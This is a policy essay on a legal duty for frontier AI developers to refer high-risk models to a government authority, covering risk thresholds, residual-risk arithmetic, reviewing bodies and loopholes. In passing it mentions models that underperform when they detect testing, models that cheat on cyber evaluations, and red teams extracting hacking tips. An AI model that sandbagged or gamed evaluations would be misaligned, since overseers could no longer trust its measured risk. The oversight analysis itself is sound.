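A numerical threshold would be the clearest, but there is more evidence for setting one for cyberattacks than for sophisticated biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from a success. For cyberattacks, all three have some basis in past incidents. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been almost no attempts, nobody has measured the chance of completing every step, and the number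 of casualties is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to give a number for biology and specify what evidence would support one.

That is a good reason to distrust a precise biological estimate, but an expert's figure still has advantages over a word like "high", because others can compare it across companies and ask what has changed since last year. *Responsible Scaling*, an early proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested a threshold of at most 0.01 percent a year, applied to the risk before safeguards. Legislators who choose a number should also consider the total risk across developers. If ten developers each carried an independent 0.1 percent annual risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 percent a year and nearly 10 percent over a decade.

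The number also needs a fixed baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare each new model with existing AI systems, because growing danger can come to seem normal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Suppose ten successive models each add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. None would reach a 0.1 percent threshold when compared with its predecessor, but together they would add 0.2 points. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by comparing the model with tools available in 2021.

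A threshold based on casualties doesn't suit automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a threshold of progress at five times the trend rate or more for at least three months. By then the field would have made at least fifteen months' normal progress, which is late for a first consultation. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at double the usual rate and automation is a plausible cause. A law should also count expected acceleration, so that consultation can start before the acceleration happens.

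### Before training, internal use, release or modification

A developer needs to test a model far more often than it needs to consult anyone. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, schedules light tests at each doubling of effective computing power and after each phase of later training. It also schedules tests before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or the company uses it for significant internal operations. A referral at each of these points would be excessive, so the duty could apply only at a few larger steps, using the latest test results.

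| Step | Why consult then | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | The developer can still change the design or prepare safeguards | It has only a forecast of what the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | Theft, sabotage and automated research can cause harm without a release | The model may change every few weeks |
| Release | The evidence is most complete, and few outsiders have had access | The model is finished, and delay costs most |
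| Major modification | New tools or weaker safeguards can make an approved model dangerous | The law has to separate major changes from routine ones |

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety arguments for concentrating on the decision to deploy, which is a reason to start the duty early. Aircraft, for example, are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. But forecasts of a model's abilities are often wrong, so before training the duty should apply only if the developer expects to create a serious risk and has no adequate plan for controlling it.

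A duty triggered only by a model's release would miss some of the most capable models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it.

Anthropic's June proposal has a useful test for modifications. It would require new safety documentation for a general release if the model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The test would cover a company that relaxed a filter without altering the model.

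### How developers estimate residual risk

This decision starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and by what steps. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. If AI raised the chance of success at the planning stage from 50 to 100 percent, the overall chance would double, but it would still be tiny if the later stages remained very hard.

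Developers then test how much the model helps. Their tests are good for the early stages and poor for the later ones. The best models in the comparison scored about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, against 22 percent for experts, but no standard test covers the delivery of a weapon. Trials in which people use the model on a longer task represent the real danger better. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under a warning level of 2 that the company had set beforehand. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may not be meaningful. A model might also do worse because it detects that it is being tested.

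Some of the reassurance comes from an assumption that novices lack laboratory skills a chatbot can't teach. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and warn that assessments based on it may create a false sense of security. If they are right, several companies' risk estimates could be too low for the same reason.

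The calculation also needs tests of the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn these tests into a risk estimate. A red team, whose job is to evade the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes and adds time for the accounts that attackers would lose to bans. It then asks experts how long a novice would persist. Suppose a novice is willing to spend ten weeks on an attack that would take eight with an unprotected model. If the safeguards add five weeks, the attack would take thirteen, and the novice probably gives up. The developer adds up such effects across many possible attackers and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

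The developer can present the result as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a threshold, with evidence for each claim. In this example the developer also estimates the risk a month ahead, so it can act before the risk crosses the threshold. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the red team is more competent than the novices and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use. The assumption about safeguards would have been false for eleven months for the contractors on Anthropic's platforms.

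Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop. One ransomware scenario required 50 such sets of numbers from each expert.

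The results can still be very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation starts from global damage of about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, before counting any help that AI gives defenders. Across the whole range, the added harm exceeds their reference level of $1 billion. For access limited to vetted customers, whether the harm exceeds that level depends on how well the vetting works, which they had to assume. A trigger needs a rule for cases like this, where plausible assumptions lead to different answers.

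### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Without safeguards, a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack in a year. Its safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts, and the law requires consultation if the residual risk is above 0.1 percent.

Residual risk = 2% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.2%

That is twice the threshold, so the duty applies. If the safeguards stop 96 percent of attempts, the residual risk is 0.08 percent and the duty does not apply. The residual risk equals the threshold when the safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts.

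| Attempts stopped | Residual risk in a year | Must the developer consult? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% | Yes |
| 90% | 0.2% | Yes |
| 95% | 0.1% | No, exactly at the threshold |
| 96% | 0.08% | No |
| 98% | 0.04% | No |

Now suppose the developer's tests support any figure from 80 to 98 percent, which puts the residual risk between 0.4 and 0.04 percent. If the central estimate is 90 percent, the developer has to consult whether the law uses the central estimate or the upper end of the risk range. If the central estimate is 96 percent, the developer can release the model without consulting anyone under a central-estimate rule. Under an upper-end rule it has to consult, because the risk is treated as 0.4 percent, four times the threshold.

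A central estimate can also understate the average risk. If 80, 96 and 98 percent are equally likely, the middle value of 96 percent gives a residual risk of 0.08 percent. But the three residual risks average about 0.17 percent, well above the threshold.

The upper-end rule gives the developer a reason to test more. If further red-teaming narrowed the range to between 95.5 and 97 percent, the highest plausible residual risk would be 0.09 percent and the duty would no longer apply. Under the central-estimate rule, a developer already at 96 percent would gain nothing from more testing and might end up with a lower estimate.

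The calculation assumes that all attempts are equally dangerous. Filters may stop mostly careless people, in which case blocking 90 percent of attempts reduces the chance of an attack by much less than 90 percent. The initial 2 percent is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent, residual risk could range from 0.02 to 0.8 percent. The worst values are unlikely to occur together, so simulating many combinations is better than multiplying the extremes. Anterola and colleagues suggest such simulations for biology, with a trigger at the 90th percentile, the value that nine in ten simulated results don't exceed.

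### False alarms, misses and who bears the doubt

Under an upper-end rule, developers will refer some models to the authority that are safe enough. Each false alarm delays a useful product and takes up officials' time, and too many could overwhelm the authority, as adverse event reports overwhelmed some ethics committees. But frontier developers produce far fewer cases than hospitals do. If an authority received eight referrals a year and only two models turned out to be above the threshold, six reviews would have been unnecessary. That seems justified if the reviews find a model that could contribute to mass casualties.

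Misses are harder to count because they may go unnoticed, and small tests can easily produce them. A model that would succeed at a dangerous task a quarter of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a developer could accurately report "0 out of 10" for a model with a substantial dangerous capability.

Choosing between central and upper estimates does not help when the assessment leaves out a danger. Anthropic's February report did not cover the company's contractor platforms. After finding the gap, the company corrected its February rating from very low to low and said that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely. This is another reason to have a failed safeguard trigger the duty on its own.

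The developer should bear the burden of uncertainty because it has most of the evidence and can pay for more tests. A drug company bears the same burden when the FDA puts its trial on hold for lack of information.

An upper-end rule is hardest on candid companies. A developer that admits to a range of 80 to 98 percent has to consult, while an overconfident one that claims 95.5 to 97 percent does not. The law therefore has to specify how developers derive the range, and an outside evaluator should be able to challenge it. It also matters that the duty is only to consult, because doubt that justifies a few weeks' delay may not justify a ban.

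### A model clause

> A developer must refer a model to the Authority before a covered step if the developer or its outside evaluator finds a serious residual risk, or if the developer cannot show that there is none. Covered steps are large-scale training, internal use, release, and any change that makes a model materially more capable or its safeguards materially weaker. A residual risk is serious if, at the 90th percentile of the estimate, the model adds more than 0.1 percent to the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 50 people. The estimate compares the model with the tools available on a date set by regulation and counts only safeguards in operation at that step. If the evidence cannot support a numerical estimate, the developer must explain its judgement in writing, and must refer the model if reasonable experts could consider the risk serious. If the developer learns that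 a safeguard on which an assessment relied is absent or ineffective, it must refer the model within two days.

The law needs to define "a model" elsewhere. Anthropic's June proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also passes a revenue or spending test.

A finding by either "the developer or its outside evaluator" can start the duty. The phrase "cannot show that there is none" puts the burden of proof on the developer. That burden is limited because the next sentence defines a serious risk, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is harmless.

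The phrase "at the 90th percentile" requires developers to use an upper estimate rather than a central one. As the dispute over EcoHealth's growth limit showed, regulations would have to prescribe the calculation method. Otherwise, two developers with the same evidence could calculate different ranges. The phrase "safeguards in operation at that step" excludes a filter that the developer intends to install later. Before training, when no safeguards are running, regulations could let the developer count those it has built and tested.

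The 0.1 percent figure comes from the invented example, and a legislature would have to choose its own. The words "adds" and "compared with the tools available on a date set by regulation" limit the test to the model's contribution and keep the baseline from rising with each release. The 50-death figure follows existing state law. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the company doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. A law that counted only harm on OpenAI's scale would leave out many attacks that state law already treats as catastrophic.

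The sentence on written judgement would cover most biological risks for now, and automated research. The standard "if reasonable experts could consider the risk serious" is deliberately easy to meet, so that a developer cannot avoid the duty just because no good estimate exists. This standard will cause arguments, but published examples would reduce them.

"Any change" covers removing a safeguard from an old model as well as training a new one. The last sentence applies between covered steps, when the model may already be in use. Its two days start when the fault is discovered, so the developer can't wait until it has worked out whether anyone was harmed.

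## Choosing whom to consult and what that body may do

The model clause refers a dangerous AI model to "the Authority" without naming a body. A legislature has to choose that body and decide whether it may forbid a release or only comment on it. These decisions affect each other, because a body that is good at testing AI models may be a poor choice for banning them.

### Four possible recipients

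| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Security clearance | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Has to compete with the companies for staff | A statute can protect it from companies, less easily from politicians | Possible, if the law provides for it | Can fine, restrict or forbid |
| Government testing institute | The strongest in government for testing models | Works closely with companies and answers to ministers | Best placed, through its links with security agencies | None today in Britain or the United States |
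| Licensed private verifier | Can pay market salaries | The company it assesses usually pays it | Each organisation has to obtain it | None of its own, though its findings can start official action |
| Expert panel | Broad, but part-time | Members may have ties to developers | Each member needs it | Usually advice only |

Private verifiers appeal to legislators who doubt that government can recruit enough specialists. The United States already has a programme, FedRAMP, that uses licensed firms to check the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this arrangement is meant for cases where officials have more work than they can handle, and there are only about five frontier developers. Khan says government staff could assess these developers directly, perhaps sooner, without taking fees from them and with easier access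 to classified evidence. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions of their models and use more of them internally.

A panel is better suited to questions of value than to technical testing. Scientists and lawyers who meet for two days can usefully discuss whether a medical model's benefits justify a given risk, but they can't spend weeks trying to get past its filters.

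The regulator should probably decide, with the testing institute doing the technical work. Companies now voluntarily give the institutes early access to models. If the institutes could also ban a model, companies would have a reason to show them less.

### What the institutes can do now

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, is the larger institute. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to the government's AI computing programme. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its testers can work fast. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that AISI released its findings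 on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. About a hundred people have been willing to serve for a time on these terms, but a permanent regulator could not safely rely on such sacrifices.

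The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and their agreements allow testing in classified settings. But Khan points out that the necessary clearances and channels for sharing secret data between agencies did not yet exist in usable form.

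The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

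The center's independence is also in doubt. It hired and lost a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others expect the White House connection to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

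NIST says the center's tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That role would make it awkward for the center to block American companies' products at home. If Congress gave CAISI the technical work, it should at least give the decision to another body and protect the center's right to publish its conclusions.

### How many teams the authority needs

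As a hypothetical example, suppose an authority receives 12 referrals a year and each takes one team eight weeks to review, for a total of 96 team-weeks of work.

12 referrals × 8 team-weeks = 96 team-weeks a year

| Teams | Team-weeks available | Share occupied | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 185% | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 104 | 92% | About 23 weeks |
| 3 | 156 | 62% | About 10 days |

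The waits are long-run averages that assume referrals arrive at random and every review takes exactly eight weeks. If review lengths vary a lot, the waits can roughly double.

Two teams could handle the expected work with eight team-weeks a year to spare, but that leaves almost no time to catch up when several files arrive together. The authority also loses any time its teams spend idle, because a team with nothing to do in March can't start on a file that arrives in June. Two teams would need about two years to clear a backlog of two reviews, which is 16 team-weeks of work. Three teams would have 60 team-weeks a year to spare and could clear it in about 14 weeks.

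Referrals would probably arrive close together, since competing developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other. Holidays and training also reduce capacity. If they leave each team 44 working weeks a year, two teams supply only 88 team-weeks and fall further behind every year.

Three teams of six need 18 people. That is less than a fifth of AISI's technical staff, but nearly half of the 40 people CAISSI could afford in the estimate above.

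Shorter tests could save an authority time, but they can miss dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so reviewers need time to check how a model obtained its score. Khan expects the cost of specialists to be a tighter limit than computing.

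### Advice, delay, veto or approval for every model

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough expertise and staff, and could recommend mitigations. The developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. This avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its customers. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate but argues that publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophic release, and that liability afterwards does not undo it. Advice would achieve even less under an escalation duty, because the company already believes the risk is serious and official agreement would add little.

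A timed delay gives other people a chance to prepare. In eight weeks, software companies could repair many of the flaws that a model like Mythos can find. Officials don't need to settle how much risk is acceptable before the delay starts, and the company knows the most it can lose. But the model is just as dangerous on the last day unless somebody has used the time to prepare. Eight weeks is too short to develop a vaccine, so a delay helps more against cyberattacks than against biological ones.

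Only a veto can stop a company that is determined to proceed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei justifies a veto by comparing frontier models to aircraft. He also acknowledges the objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. That objection is weaker here than in most fields, because the authority would start with a description of the risk from the company or its evaluator.

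A more serious danger is that officials could use a veto to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic suggests several limits in its June framework, such as requiring the agency to go to court, holding equally capable models to the same standards, and letting developers challenge a decision quickly. These would help against favouritism, but giving an authority more power over companies would still discourage them from admitting that a risk is serious, because they would have more to lose.

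If every model needed approval, review would not depend on developers judging their own models dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They could later decide on release as well. Developers would submit a safety case, as operators of nuclear power plants do.

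Belfield expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. But developers now release several versions a year. If 60 models a year each needed an eight-week review, the authority would need ten teams to keep up. Lighter reviews of minor versions would reduce the workload, but somebody would still have to decide which versions were minor.

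When the duty to consult starts with the company's own finding, the best choice is probably an automatic delay backed by a veto. The authority could forbid the release only if it found in writing that the risk was still serious, and the company could challenge that finding in court within weeks. If most referrals ended with extra safeguards rather than bans, companies would have less reason to fear making one.

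### When the deadline passes without an answer

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even if the cause was a shortage of staff or hardware. Without such a rule, an agency could block any model by doing nothing. Khan objects that the rule would constrain companies least when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

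OpenAI's rule may suit models that nobody has identified as dangerous. A referral is more like a clinical trial on hold, which stays suspended until the FDA answers, so silence should not count as permission. The company still needs protection against waiting forever, which a series of fixed dates could provide:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The authority receives a complete file and has eight weeks to answer |
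| 26 April | If it has not answered, it gets four more weeks and must publish the fact that it is late, without naming the model |
| 24 May | If it still has not answered, the case passes to the minister or head of department, who has two weeks to decide in writing |
| 7 June | If there is still no decision, the company can ask a court to order one, and the standstill continues until the decision arrives |

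The authority should also have only a few days to reject a file as incomplete, so that it can't postpone the first date by repeatedly asking for more documents.

Rules about what happens when the body does not answer cannot make up for too few staff. With two teams in the earlier example, most referrals would still be waiting for an answer on 24 May, and the minister would decide without a finished review.

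### Why not simply stop?

A company that is sure a risk is unacceptable should simply stop, as the sponsor of a drug trial should. But the model clause also covers risks that are serious only at the upper end of an estimate. If every developer in that position had to abandon its AI model, the public would lose many useful and reasonably safe products, and developers would have an even stronger reason to report a narrow range.

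Stopping also leaves some decisions that a company shouldn't make alone. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The government may know from secret intelligence which attacks are already under way, and so which defenders need the model first. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a serious promise, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether that point has been reached and when to stop.

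The opposite objection is that a company will use the consultation to justify proceeding. A drafter can make this harder by stating that neither an answer nor silence frees a company from its own safety framework or from liability. An executive should also have to sign the decision to release and describe the remaining risk. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei similarly argues that compliance with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

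Even so, an authority that has a veto and doesn't use it will share responsibility for what follows. No clause can prevent that, and it may not be a bad thing. Officials who expect to share the blame will probably read the file more carefully, though some may become too cautious.

### Who holds which position in 2026

In September 2026 a coalition of consumer and AI safety groups asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were then negotiating a bill that would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing. The main dispute was over who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

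OpenAI's blueprint would limit the government to giving advice before a model's release, while Anthropic accepts a narrowly limited government power to block or deter dangerous models. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News.

Critics often describe the companies' proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

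The charge can mean that established companies want expensive rules to keep out new competitors. Khan compares audits and evaluations under OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. An escalation duty is less open to this criticism because a start-up pays for a review only if it has a risk to refer, although it still has to pay for the tests beforehand.

Khan's other, more troubling concern is that even a neutral law will enforce the industry's idea of what is dangerous if developers help write the tests and supply the measurements. The authority will need developers' advice because they have most of the expertise, but it should publish its methods and keep the final say over them. It will also need to hire developers' former employees. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs. The New York Times reported that AISI's chair,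 Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. An AI law could require anyone who decides a referral to sell their stakes in AI developers.

Other critics worry that delays would help China catch up. Amodei gives this worry some weight and opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wants slower development and tight controls on exports to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

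The worry about losing the lead over China is strongest if that lead is only a few months, because repeated eight-week delays could use up much of it. But the delays would apply only to referred models, and the companies could continue other work. Rushing a release is also risky if China or anyone else can misuse the model.

### Confidentiality and several jurisdictions

A referral file would be worth stealing because it would contain the requests that got past the model's safeguards. The authority might also have access to a version of the model with no safeguards. Officials could reduce the risk of theft by testing on the developer's own computers instead of taking a copy of the model. CAISI has also worked with the non-profit OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluation methods (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

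Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators not copy, keep or disclose confidential information. The authority could adopt the same rule, with the file exempt from public-records law.

An authority should make its standard public, even though the evidence may have to stay secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the next month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People can't tell whether a company has met a standard they aren't allowed to read. An authority could safely publish its standard, along with the number of referrals, how long they took and how they ended.

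Most frontier developers sell their models in many countries, so a single finding could require a developer to consult several authorities. Suppose three authorities have standstills of 6, 8 and 14 weeks. A worldwide release would wait 14 weeks if the company consulted them all on the same day, but 28 if it consulted them one after another. The laws should let a developer send every authority the same file at once, with one authority leading the technical review.

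Governments have begun to cooperate on testing. The AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. An international network of government bodies has also listed shared practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Governments can agree on how to test a model much more easily than on how much risk to accept, so each authority would need to keep the power to make its own decision.

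The United States might also hesitate to share a file that European officials could use to fine an American company. A treaty or other agreement could restrict the use of shared files to safety decisions, except where the company had lied. None of this would help if the company published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in a country with no duty to consult. Anyone could then download the model, so standstills elsewhere would have little effect.

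### Hazards too urgent for a standstill

If customers are already using a dangerous model, the company should restrict it first and consult afterwards, as sponsors of European drug trials do with urgent safety measures. If the company does nothing, the authority needs the power to order a restriction the same day. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests provisional measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

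In other cases, delay could do harm. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals through a software flaw, and an unreleased model can repair it. The authority should be able to approve the model's use by named engineers within a day while it continues to review a wider release. That requires officials who are on duty at weekends and already have the right clearances.

Some emergencies will also involve foreign governments. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. An authority that learned of a stolen model, or of an AI system attacking computers abroad, would need to be able to use such a hotline immediately.

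## How a company could avoid the duty, and how to prevent it

A veto and weekend staff help an authority only if it learns about dangerous models. A company can withhold a serious finding, or run its assessment so that it never reaches one. The law has to work even on a company that considers only its own interests, although many people who build frontier models worry about these risks and some would refer a model whatever the consequences.

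### When silence is cheaper

Such a company stays silent when:

Cost of delay > chance of detection × penalty

In an illustrative case, the standstill lasts eight weeks and costs the company $50 million a week. If the company hides its finding, the authority has a 20 percent chance of discovering this and imposing a $1 billion penalty.

Cost of delay = 8 × $50 million = $400 million

Expected penalty = 20% × $1 billion = $200 million

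The company saves $200 million by saying nothing. This saving disappears if the chance of detection rises above 40 percent, the penalty rises above $2 billion, or the delay falls below four weeks. A combination of smaller changes can also remove it. With a six-week delay, a 25 percent chance of detection and a $1.25 billion penalty, the expected penalty of $312.5 million exceeds the $300 million cost of the delay.

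The $1 million maximum penalty in California's SB 53 is negligible compared with these figures. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with a developer's global revenue and with repeated violations, which would at least grow with the profits from an early release.

The formula leaves out several things. Two of them favor referral. The company gets part of the $400 million back, because some customers will buy the model eight weeks later, and hiding a finding exposes it to lawsuits, and to the loss of customers and staff if something goes wrong. A third favors silence, because an authority with a veto might forbid the release. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of losing a product worth $5 billion, a referral costs it another $500 million on average, and hiding the finding is cheaper until the chance of detection reaches 90 percent.

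An authority has to prove a violation as well as detect it. It has a strong case if it finds a memo headed "serious residual risk", but only a disagreement between experts if it thinks a risk recorded as 0.08 percent should have been 0.12 percent. A company that wants to avoid the duty is therefore safer influencing the assessment's result than hiding the assessment.

### Nine ways to avoid a referral

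| Method | Sign that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the risk just under the line | Estimates fall between the first draft and the final version, with no new evidence | Have someone else rate a random sample of near-threshold cases |
| Counting safeguards not yet built | The assessment lists filters that are not running on release day | Count only working safeguards, and check them that day |
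| Inflating benefits | The benefits grow after the risk estimate comes in | Keep benefits out of the trigger |
| Weak or late testing | Few attempts, small budgets, or results dated after the release decision | Set a minimum effort, and allow no release before the results |
| Leaving conclusions unwritten | Test results with no rating, or meetings with no minutes | Require a signed rating by a fixed date, and treat a missing one as serious |
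| Splitting a project | Several related products, each a little below the threshold | Assess together any products that customers can combine |
| Revising the threshold | The wording changes between the test and the release | Apply the version in force when testing began |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | A change of evaluator after a bad report, or a fee too low for the work | Assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund |
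| Burying the authority in trivial notices | Many minor referrals, with the serious one deep in the pile | Put the worst finding on the first page, and let officials return trivial files within days |

Regulators have seen the first method in pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent teams to repeat the measurements. They found that 29 percent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it.

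With hundreds of plants, a cluster of results just under the limit is easy to see. A frontier developer may write only five or ten assessments a year, so a cluster proves little and the drafts are better evidence. Suppose the company estimates in Monday's draft that its safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts, which would require a referral in the earlier example, and raises the estimate to 96 percent in Friday's version, which would not. An auditor should ask what the company learned between the two versions.

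A company may at first count unbuilt safeguards in good faith. For example, a team expects to finish a filter before launch and writes the assessment on that basis, but the filter is late and the launch goes ahead without it. An auditor who reads only the assessment will not see that the filter is missing.

A company can avoid the duty by overstating benefits only if the law lets benefits offset risk, as the FRONTIER Act's test of adequate safeguards would. Benefits are relevant to whether the authority should allow a release, but not to whether the company should tell it about the risk.

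A company can also avoid the duty by not testing thoroughly for risks. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a firm that would rather not know whether its smokestack scrubber is faulty, because finding out makes the regulator more likely to find out too. A developer could give its testers only two days, or schedule the hardest tests for the week after release. The model clause makes this tactic less useful, since a developer that can't show there is no serious risk has to refer the AI model. But a weak test can appear to rule out a serious risk, so regulations should still specify the number of attempts and the computing budget for tests.

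Staff who fear lawsuits have an ordinary reason not to write down their conclusions. One commentator quoted by Pfaff and colleagues warned that a company's audit of itself could become a "prosecutorial road map". If nobody rates the test results, the company has made no formal finding. A deadline for the rating, say five working days after the last test, would close this loophole.

Suppose a developer sells a model that designs proteins and a separate agent that runs laboratory equipment. Each adds 0.06 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so neither reaches a threshold of 0.1. Together they add about 0.12, or more if each makes the other more dangerous. The developer may have split them for good commercial reasons, but if the law requires a joint assessment, the authority doesn't need to prove an intent to avoid the duty.

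Some companies have already weakened their frameworks. Holding a developer to the old threshold for its current model can still allow real improvements, because the developer can apply a better threshold to its next model.

Anthropic calls the search for a lenient reviewer "evaluator shopping". Gujarat had several rules against it. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet before the experiment, plants and auditors said an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

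Trivial notices can also make a reporting scheme seem to work better than it does. A 1998 newsletter from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described 600 violations that companies had reported themselves. Apparently 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local officials about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Nothing suggests that GTE meant to distract anyone, but an official who only counted notices would have learned very little about pollution.

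### The theory of self-reporting

GTE reported its batteries under a scheme that reduces fines for companies that come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why such schemes can work. Suppose a company has broken a rule and faces a 20 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty. The authority offers a fixed penalty of just under $200 million to any company that reports itself. A company that looks only at cost will accept, because the offer is slightly less than the $200 million it would expect to pay on average by staying silent. The difference is small, so the offer hardly weakens the deterrent.

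The authority benefits because it no longer has to search for the companies that report themselves. Those companies also exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which most would prefer. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) describes a further benefit from later models by the economist Innes, in which companies that report also repair the damage, while the others repair it only if they are caught.

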